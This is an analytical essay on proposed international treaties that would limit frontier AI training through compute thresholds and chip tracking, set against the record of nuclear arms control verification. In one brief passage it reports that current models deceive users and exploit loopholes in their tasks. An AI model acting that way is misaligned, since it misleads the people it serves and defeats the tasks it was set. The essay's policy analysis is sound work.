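# International treaties on advanced AI and chip monitoring: what nuclear arms control suggests about feasibility

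## AI chips, training compute and the nuclear agreements

Several groups propose an international treaty on advanced AI that would limit the training of the most capable systems and check compliance by tracking the specialised chips that the training needs. No such treaty exists. The proposals take much of their design from nuclear arms control, where states have the most practice at checking one another's promises about dangerous technology. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counted more than fifty years of international monitoring in that field and over a dozen agreements that required it. People who study this record disagree about what it implies for AI. Their disagreement is easier to follow with some facts about chips, a few terms and an outline of what the nuclear agreements did.

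### Chips and training compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work that produces their successors. Developers make these models by training a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. The training software feeds the network a piece of data, measures the error in its output, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text and other material. Nearly all of this computation is multiplication and addition, and AI chips are processors built to do many of these operations at once.

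Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). It follows from the hardware:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak operations per second} \times \text{share of peak achieved} \times \text{seconds}$$

By the time *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) set out the case for governing AI through its hardware, Amazon's cloud business had announced a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, a model made by the American firm Nvidia. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If the cluster ran at 40% of that speed for 90 days, it would perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A single chip would need almost 5,000 years for the same job, and a thousand chips about five. Developers therefore use thousands of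 chips, wired tightly together because chips training one model must constantly exchange partial results. To compare stocks of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each the computing capacity of one H100.

A treaty could limit either training compute or the number of chips. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer must declare a run, accept monitoring of it, or not start it. A cap on the number of chips at one site doesn't change whether a run is legal, but makes it take longer.

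Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues note that some specialised systems perform impressively with far less compute than frontier models use. Better algorithms also make models more capable for the same number of operations, so a fixed FLOP threshold would allow more capable models each year. Baker therefore expects that states would have to keep updating the threshold.

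Proposals concentrate on training because inference, the running of a finished model, is much harder to police. Sastry and colleagues point out that one copy of a model runs on relatively little hardware, and that thieves can steal and copy a model. By the inference stage, a dangerous model already exists and copies of it can be anywhere.

An AI model needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips, but chips are easier to control than data or algorithms. Once published, data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost and cannot be recalled. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A chip is a physical object that only one user can occupy at a time, and whoever holds it can unplug it. Inspectors can count chips and read their specifications. Large clusters are also conspicuous because they use so much power. Sastry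 and colleagues calculate that the 20,000-chip cluster draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, networking and storage are included. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.

The supply chain is also concentrated in a few companies. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC relies on, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. These shares are several years old, and Sastry and colleagues warned that the concentration might not last. They also conceded that a state could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which models it hosts.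 Developers might also learn to spread training across many smaller sites, they acknowledged.

### The vocabulary of arms control

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, define arms control as agreements between states to control the research, development, production, fielding or use of certain weapons. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, quotes an older, broader definition that covers all military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. Neither definition fits frontier AI exactly, because private companies build most of it and sell it to civilians.

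A treaty binds its members under international law. A state usually signs first and takes on the full obligation when it ratifies, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate. A political commitment is a promise without legal force. On 19 November 2026, for example, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement laid out no steps toward limiting arsenals.

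The legal form may matter less than it seems. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that it has had little effect on whether arms control works, and that states comply mainly because they expect rivals to answer a violation in kind. Much of their evidence concerns wartime conduct, such as the use of poison gas in the First World War despite a ban. An AI treaty, by contrast, would restrain development in peacetime, when a formal text has more time to influence what states do.

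Verification is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether the parties keep an agreement. States do it in two main ways. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote systems, which it can use without anyone's permission. On-site inspection sends people into the other side's facilities, and its scope varies a great deal. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors made routine and short-notice visits under the START I treaty of 1991. At certain plants they also kept watch around the clock, checking every vehicle and container large enough to hold a forbidden item.

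Access of that kind involves what the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe as a trade-off between transparency and security, because the information that shows a state is complying may also show a rival where to strike or what to copy.

### Three families of nuclear agreement

Baker sorts the nuclear agreements by what they tried to stop.

Non-proliferation agreements aim to keep more states from getting nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states kept their weapons and every other member promised never to make any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that promise through safeguards, which are declarations, accounting and inspections meant to show that no nuclear material has gone from power stations to weapons. The agency can report a violator to the UN Security Council but cannot punish one. The 2015 Iran deal, also a non-proliferation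 agreement, was a political commitment under which Iran accepted tighter limits and closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions.

Nuclear arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited weapons the two countries already had. The limits applied mostly to missiles, launchers and bombers, which are large enough to see. Early agreements relied only on national technical means, such as satellites, for verification. Inspections began with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

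Test bans forbid nuclear explosions. These explosions produce sound waves, seismic waves and sometimes radioactive particles, which sensors far outside the testing country can detect.

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | National technical means | In force |
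| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear weapons in all member states but five | IAEA safeguards | In force; last three review conferences failed |
| SALT I, 1972 | Numbers of long-range missile launchers | National technical means | Expired 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | National technical means | Ended 2002, when the US withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Data exchange, on-site inspection, national technical means | Ended 2019, when the US withdrew over a Russian violation |
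| START I, 1991 | Long-range missiles and bombers, and the warheads attributed to them | As for INF, with continuous monitoring of some plants | Expired 2009 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | International sensor network; on-site inspection once in force | Never entered into force |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers per side | Data exchange, periodic inspection, national technical means | Expired February 2026 |
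| Iran deal, 2015 | Iran's enrichment of uranium, to 3.67% | IAEA inspection beyond ordinary safeguards | Defunct |

Only the Partial Test Ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty are still in force, and no binding limit on the American and Russian arsenals remains. SALT I and START I expired. The United States left the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal while, in Perkovich's account, the other side was complying. Russia broke the INF Treaty by deploying a forbidden missile. New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023, three years before the treaty lapsed.

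The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force but is under strain. Its review conference in May 2026 ended without an agreed text, and *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran. Iran has not let inspectors into the sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Before the bombing, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. It now cannot say where 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium is, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

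The Comprehensive Test Ban is unusual because states have mostly stopped testing even though it is not in force. It has 179 parties, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) gives these figures and reports that fewer than 12 of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 took place in the past three decades. The treaty's sensor network also works, with over 90% of its 337 planned facilities in service, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a guide to the treaty by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The treaty may not deserve all the credit for the decline in testing, since a state with a proven arsenal has less need to test.

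### What "feasible" covers

Baker found no known major failure in the strongest monitoring system of each family of agreements, though weaker predecessors missed secret facilities, and his count would not include a violation that nobody discovered. Most of the agreements still lapsed. Whether inspectors can check a promise is a separate question from whether governments will make and keep it, so the feasibility of an AI treaty involves at least six questions.

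1. Can anyone track the chips? The IAEA follows uranium and plutonium, which are rare and give off radiation. Chips do not, though few factories can make the best ones.
2. Can inspectors tell what the chips are doing? The same data centre can train a new model or serve customers with an old one, much as the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb.
3. Would states accept the checks? The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which few people would have predicted in 1960. AI companies and armed forces have secrets of another kind, in software that a visitor might copy.
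4. Would the others catch a cheat in time? The measure here is breakout time, the time a violator would need to get from permitted activity to the forbidden capability. Detection that comes later than that is only news.
5. Do the leading states want limits? Lamberth and Scharre observe that arms control most often succeeds with weapons that are not especially valuable. Cold War critics went further and said that rivals could agree only once relations were good enough to make agreement unnecessary. Perkovich, who recounts the jibe, replies that restraint can itself improve relations.
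6. Can the public move them? Pressure does not always point toward restraint. When President Lyndon Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier in 1967, in the letter that opened the way to SALT I, he complained that Congress and public opinion were pushing him to build more.

An AI treaty could fail on any one of the first five questions. The answers may also be mixed. For example, a scheme might track new chips well but old ones badly, or suit the United States but not China.

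There are three answers to these questions, each based on a different view of the nuclear record. Advocates of a verified halt, who already have a draft treaty, believe the United States and China could lead the world in stopping the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks (the US government has used the term for all AI since September 2026). Advocates of smaller agreements argue that strong nuclear verification grew out of weaker versions and that AI verification will have to develop the same way. Baker's advice to start with a limited, expandable monitoring system fits this view best. Sceptics argue that states have rarely given up a technology they thought decisive, so the precedents count against a treaty.

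## The case for a verified halt led by the United States and China

The most detailed plan for a halt is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. The paper begins with the risk that AI will cause human extinction, which many experts put at around 10%. Governments make the nuclear industry guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

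Scher and colleagues believe that developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. A model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can give it a particular goal by adjusting its parameters by hand. Current models deceive users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to stop them. If a superintelligent system had the wrong goals, people might not get a second chance to correct them. The draft does not defend this view at length, and much of the plan looks excessive to anyone who rejects the view. But Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also reduce the risks of misuse, mass unemployment and war, so a government might support one for other reasons.

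One country cannot remove the risk by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps two years if everyone else were free to continue. In the mathematical model of AI pauses in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a rival that starts six months behind takes about a year to overtake a leader that pauses alone. The halt therefore has to cover the whole world, and the United States and China have to lead it because they do most frontier development.

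The halt also has to start before anyone trains a dangerous model. A treaty that came too late would have to police inference as well as training, which *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper that starts from the MIRI draft, concludes may be prohibitively difficult. Inspectors would have to bring even small clusters under control, and then either detect forbidden work, such as weapons design, or ensure that the chips ran only approved models. Scher and colleagues left the use of existing models mostly free because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much. Developers have since trained far more capable models, so a government that took up the draft today would have to reassess that judgement.

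An earlier treaty proposal, from 2023, called for an international cap on training compute. Article I of the MIRI text comes almost word for word from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but it replaces "treaty" with "agreement" and drops "shall". Because "shall" usually marks a legal obligation in diplomatic drafting, dropping it may leave room for a political commitment, although other articles still use the word.

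### What the draft would require

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body, an agency under the Council, would track chips, review training runs and propose rule changes. Either Council member could veto the agency's decisions. The agency's director-general could change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Scher and colleagues keep the Council small so that it can act quickly. They expect the two powers to persuade nearly every other state to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and to hold sanctions in reserve.

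Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance whether a planned model would meet that definition, so the limits apply to training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it; only techniques on an approved list |
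| Over 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a finished model, over 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

The draft treats any unauthorised run over the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose.

These limits are far below current practice. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the cluster of 20,000 H100s in the earlier example would pass 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins and because they wanted to leave a margin for better algorithms. The technical body could permit larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

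The separate limit on post-training, the further training of a finished model, covers models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. A treaty cannot recall those copies, but it can forbid large modifications to them.

A rule about clusters makes the rule about training enforceable. Any connected set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would be enough to count. An H100 performs almost 2 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, a coarse number format that makes training faster. If 16 of them ran at half that speed, they would reach the monitored threshold in

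$$\frac{10^{22}}{16 \times 0.5 \times 1.98 \times 10^{15}} \approx 630{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 7.3\ \text{days}$$

and the forbidden one in two years. Someone with undeclared chips could thus cross the lower line in a week, but would find the upper one impractical.

Members would have 120 days to find and register their clusters, though smaller clusters are harder to find. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres would stay where they are. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onward, and the Council could cap yearly production. If inspectors could not establish what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

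Compute limits alone would become less effective as algorithms improved, so Article VIII also restricts research on better methods of training general-purpose models, ways of spreading training over scattered sites, and faster AI chips. The technical body would sort such work into a controlled class, which members must monitor, and a prohibited class, which nobody may fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications would stay legal. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They think members could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

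MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, sets out the enforcement articles. A member has five days to answer an inquiry about its conduct. If the Council confirms a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the member give up hardware or call for sanctions. In an emergency, or once other means have failed, members may go as far as targeted cyber or military attacks against anyone credibly trying to build superintelligence, inside or outside the agreement. A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and help the others make sure it does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence.

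### How well the borrowed clauses fit

Nearly every article comes with precedents, many of them from nuclear and chemical arms control. Scher and colleagues claim little for them. A precedent shows that states can adopt a mechanism, they write, and does not guarantee that it will work for AI. For several of the borrowings the fit is easy to judge:

| Provision | Precedent | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limits on training | Threshold Test Ban of 1974, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons | Good in form. Kilotons measure destructive power directly, while FLOP only stand in for capability |
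| Declaring and consolidating clusters | START I's exchange of coordinates and site diagrams | Good for large data centres, poor for three servers in an office |
| Monitoring chip factories | INF Treaty inspectors at missile plant gates, who could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles | Partial. A missile is recognisable by its size, and a chip's function is not visible from outside |
| Monitoring chips in use | IAEA cameras and seals; START I's sharing of missile-test data | Partial. A camera can show that nobody moved a chip, but not what the chip computed |
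| Binding private companies | US laws that carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on ozone | Good |
| Other work for researchers | International Science and Technology Center, which gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful projects | Partial. Those scientists had lost their funding, while AI researchers would be leaving very well-paid jobs |
| Use of force | Chapter VII of the UN Charter | Loose. Outside self-defence, the Charter has the Security Council authorise force; the draft lets members act on their own evidence, subject to the Council's review |

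Article I of the MIRI text, like that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, makes a broad promise. The nuclear treaty's first article bars states that have the weapons from passing them on, while the MIRI text bars everyone from building superintelligence at all. The MIRI ban would also have to hold everywhere, since a single superintelligence would, according to Scher and colleagues, be as dangerous as a full nuclear war. The nuclear treaty did not meet that standard. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea joined and later left. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match because it bans a class of weapon for all its members. An AI ban would be easier in one respect, because nobody has a superintelligence to give up.

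The precedent cited for the Executive Council is the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the two bodies are only slightly alike. The Board has 35 members and can find a state in breach over that state's objections, as it did with Iran. The Executive Council would have two members and act by consensus, so it could not make such a finding against either of them. The United States or China also appears able to block challenge inspections of its own sites. The draft takes these short-notice visits from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. Article III of the draft instead requires the Council to approve each visit. In practice, the two leaders would be restrained by each other's intelligence services and by fear of a response in kind, much as under SALT and START. That is a respectable model,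 but it offers other members little protection if both leaders cheat.

SALT I, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and START I all forbade each side to interfere with the other's national technical means, and the MIRI draft has a similar rule. The rule suits the largest data centres, which satellites can observe. However, the draft also counts cyber operations as national technical means, and hackers can reach trade secrets that satellites cannot photograph. If a state may not interfere with a rival's cyber collection, it is unclear how far it may defend its own networks. Negotiators would have to settle this without guidance from the Cold War treaties.

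Restrictions on research have the weakest precedent. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. That law kept rivals from learning what American scientists found but let the scientists keep working. The draft would stop the research itself in every country. The nearest nuclear equivalent is a test ban, which stops one kind of experiment but allows design work.

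Beijing claims Taiwan, the home of TSMC, as Chinese territory. The draft's answer has a precedent, because Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Under the AI agreement, however, China would have a veto over the inspecting body, and Taiwan might find that much harder to accept.

### Adoption and exit

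Scher and colleagues concede that their halt would give up the benefits of more capable AI and the American lead. They acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information, that industry and financial markets would bear costs, and that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They think, however, that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. They also say that many of their numbers are guesses.

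They also acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI were all saying that AI development needed to slow down, but The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* listed competition with China, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then proposed measures for rival governments that ranged from a ban on a few dangerous uses to a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Even the speed limit falls well short of a halt.

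The draft therefore comes with a staged plan. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin tracking the chips within its borders. They would then open secure channels between officials, warn each other of major training runs and disclose what their most powerful systems can do. Next, they would test inspection methods together, then accept binding limits and admit other states. MIRI thinks a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could speed this up.

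Arms control did develop in steps like these, and the staged approach brings the plan closer to the case for smaller agreements than its headline suggests. It also conflicts with the plan's warning that chips will spread and models will become more dangerous the longer governments wait, because training continues during each of the early stages.

The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they do not know how hard alignment is and want an agreement that can last long enough even if it proves very hard. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher contrasted this with plans that leave only a couple of months for alignment work.

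Critics object that the plan provides no way to end the halt. They fear that AI development would stop for thirty years and then move very fast, when a slow, supervised advance would have been safer. The draft lists possible conditions for lifting the limits: years of success in alignment research, expert agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Defenders add that governments able to control the pace of development could still choose a slow advance after the halt.

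Those replies leave gaps. The conditions include no measurable test, and since the Council acts by consensus, either member could keep the limits in place indefinitely by withholding its consent. The defenders also assume that the coalition would still exist and control the chips decades later. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of someone else's secret project against the danger of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

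### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a halt of about ten years that would depend mainly on what chip factories produce. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, a Nautilus article by two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explains the idea. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training needs. They could also set the chips to run only models that had passed safety tests. Owners would retire their old chips as the new ones arrived.

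In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen describe one type of inference-only chip, which would have an approved model's weights built into its circuits. Such chips already exist, but few buyers want them because new models replace old ones so quickly. A pause would remove that drawback. Their proposal would still let scientists use training-capable chips for declared research in internationally governed "preserves".

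Fithian argues that cheating on the scale that matters would be hard to hide. Training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and he says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Even if 100,000 chips were no faster than H100s and ran at 40% of their peak for four months, they would perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 400 times MIRI's limit.

That gap reflects the two plans' different definitions of a violation. Fithian and Holliday want to stop anyone from advancing beyond the present frontier, and doing so takes an enormous number of chips. MIRI's limit also forbids new models far below the frontier, and someone with a thousand H100s could break it in about a month. Fithian and Holliday's plan can therefore tolerate more missing chips, but it has a smaller margin if training becomes much more efficient. MIRI's plan restricts research to protect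 its margin. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday treat the pace of efficiency gains as one factor in how long the pause can last.

Over time the chip plan may have an advantage. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, growth in computing power during a pause shortens the time that others have to respond to cheating. The MIRI draft lets factories keep making chips that can train models, subject to monitoring and any yearly cap. The draft acknowledges that this might make breakout time too short, whereas a country that had to rebuild the whole industry could need a decade or more. It allows the chips because running existing models is so useful. Inference-only chips would keep much of that benefit without adding to the stock of chips that a violator could use for training. The nearest nuclear counterpart is low-enriched uranium, which can fuel a power station but not a bomb. A state with centrifuges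 can enrich it further, but a finished inference-only chip should be very hard to convert if the design works as intended.

The first years would be the hardest because, until the new chips arrived in bulk, states would have to find and register the existing ones and check that nobody was training AI on them. This would require much the same inspections as the MIRI draft. Fithian expects the verification tools to take some time to become reliable. The Mint article lists other doubts: governments may lack patience, an incomplete census of old chips could undermine the pause, and the developers of the approved models could become privileged monopolists.

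The paper claims only that nuclear history suggests an agreement is worth trying. It studies a case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided that each can verify the other's compliance. It argues that neither would then cheat because they are in a repeated game, where a state that breaks the deal gains something now but loses more later when cooperation collapses. This reasoning holds for most arms races but is weaker for superintelligence, because a government that expected the winner to gain lasting dominance would care little about later rounds.

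## The case for smaller agreements first

Both plans for a halt need intrusive inspections almost from the first day, and no AI company has ever undergone inspections of that kind. The nuclear powers took decades to reach them. Advocates of smaller agreements regard this as the main lesson of the record, and Baker made a detailed argument for it in 2023. He has three premises:

1. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failure.
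2. Each of them succeeded a weaker system.
3. With preparation, the main foreseeable obstacles to verifying AI agreements would be no harder than obstacles that some nuclear system overcame.

The verification systems with a clean record are the INF, START and New START inspections, the test ban's sensor network, and IAEA safeguards in countries that have also accepted an Additional Protocol. An Additional Protocol opens more sites to inspectors and makes it politically easier to investigate a suspicious one. Every serious attempt to cheat under these systems that Baker knows of came to light, but there were at most a few, so the sample is small.

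It is easier to document how weak inspection arrangements grew stronger. IAEA inspectors at first covered only research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a state. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before extending them to long-range ones, where more was at stake. Early safeguards missed some secret weapons programmes. All of these were discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb, but Iraq's came close enough that governments greatly strengthened the safeguards.

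To compare this with AI, Baker considered rules on training with thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors would check compliance through mechanisms built into the chips. One rule might stop the training of a large model once its ability to mount cyberattacks reached a set level. He then discussed each of the main obstacles.

- **Secrecy.** Companies and armed forces would fear for their data and software. If inspectors had a way to check a chip without reading what was on it, the remaining worry would be their physical closeness to secrets, which states accepted in the nuclear case.
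- **Cost.** Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspections, including interruptions to work, at or below what states accepted for non-proliferation. This holds only if the rules stay limited to large-scale development in data centres and ordinary consumer chips offer no way round them.
- **Law and habit.** No inspectorate for AI has legal powers or precedents to build on. A limited first system would supply some of both, and would let companies learn at low stakes whether they could live with inspection.

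To prepare, engineers have to develop ways to check hardware that protect secrets, resist attack and are affordable. Governments have to build an initial, incomplete verification system, with the powers to close its gaps quickly once they want to.

Baker acknowledges that his argument covers only verification and that negotiations could still fail because of international tension, lobbying or technology that moves too fast for the negotiators. He also thought states were less willing to pay for verification in AI than in nuclear weapons, because AI security was a low priority in 2023, though he expected that this might change. The third premise has a weakness. If one nuclear system overcame the secrecy problem and a different one overcame the cost problem, it doesn't follow that a single AI system could overcome both.

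### What a first agreement could contain

The least demanding design gives each side warning of what the other is doing and leaves both free to continue. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) outlines such an agreement between the United States and China. Neither country could start a training run above a set amount of compute without declaring it in advance and submitting it to monitoring. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled secretariat would compare narrow reports from those records with chip inventories and request access to a site if the evidence suggested a breach. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access.

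Many of these measures also appear in the MIRI draft, so after using them for a few years, governments could turn the threshold for declaring training runs into a limit on them. Until then, the agreement would not restrain anyone. It would also miss some progress, because a reasoning model can gain abilities from extra computation at inference, without a new training run to declare.

Daley attaches three conditions to the bargain. Both sides must expect development to continue, and neither can believe that a short lead would become a lasting monopoly. Each must also want to avoid an emergency effort to catch up more than it wants to hide its own work. If a large lead could be decisive, the leading country would refuse to give the warnings, though the other would welcome them. Daley assumes these conditions hold without trying to prove it. He also warns that protecting secrets conflicts with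 removing doubt about compliance.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI. In Foreign Affairs, Trager (2026) proposes a standards body that governments could set up within months. He would pattern it on the organisations that set rules for civil aviation and shipping, and above all on the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering.

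The Financial Action Task Force began in 1989 as a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration. Its members assess whether each country's laws and regulators are effective, rather than inspecting banks themselves, and put countries that fail on a grey list or a black list. A bank that mishandles a risky client can face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollars, so banks often stop dealing with blacklisted countries. Membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply the standards. A former official who helped design those standards argues in Fortune (2026) that they changed behaviour on a large scale without decades of treaty ratification.

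An AI body would likewise certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. Its standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks, or allow AI systems to develop their successors only under strict supervision. Members could refuse to sell chips, cloud services and the best models to countries that failed certification, and refuse to import AI products whose supply chains ran through those countries. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) earlier suggested that a country might have to apply such import and export rules itself before being certified.

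Trager points out that anyone can check whether a country has adopted the standards, because laws are public. Checking whether companies obey those laws is harder, so he would rely on data from the firms that supply computing power and on information that developers agree to share.

Blacklisting also works best on countries that would lose more from exclusion than their trading partners would. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75% and China's at 15%. Smaller states have some leverage through the supply chain. The Netherlands could withhold its lithography machines, South Korea its memory, and Japan and Taiwan the materials for making chips. But using that leverage against the United States would mean defying the country they rely on for defence. Trager's plan therefore depends on the United States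 and China joining willingly, which he thinks is likely if their trading partners sign up.

A third design is meant for a treaty with many members. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, examines 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation 47% of the time, and these inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. These figures show what negotiators chose, which is not always what worked best.

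Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that would take its institutional form from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors visit private industry. It would also have a permanent monitoring network, modelled on the one for the nuclear test ban, to gather data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, and any information companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely and other sites when the data looked odd or a member asked.

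An unusual pattern of computing could also automatically trigger a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want this because states have tended not to demand these inspections when a great power backs the suspect. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, either leading power appears able to block a visit.

Governments already hold some of the data the network would use, such as chip export records, so they could start pooling it before anyone agreed to inspections. Staffing the inspectorate would be harder, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspectors would also have to keep revising their methods, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work.

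### Domestic rules as a first step

Daley's agreement and Trager's standards body both depend on national laws that don't yet exist in the United States, and some people would start with those laws. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) set out a sequence in which companies would first adopt safety measures voluntarily, individual countries would then impose them, and an agency like the IAEA would eventually take over. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) also recommends moving from domestic rules to international ones as early as possible. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing the American frontier would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models by training on their outputs or stealing them. It makes this argument in response to the usual objection that American rules would give China the lead.

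Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals on 30 November 2026. Anthropic's chief executive wrote its proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines an American law and again rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had set out three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments.

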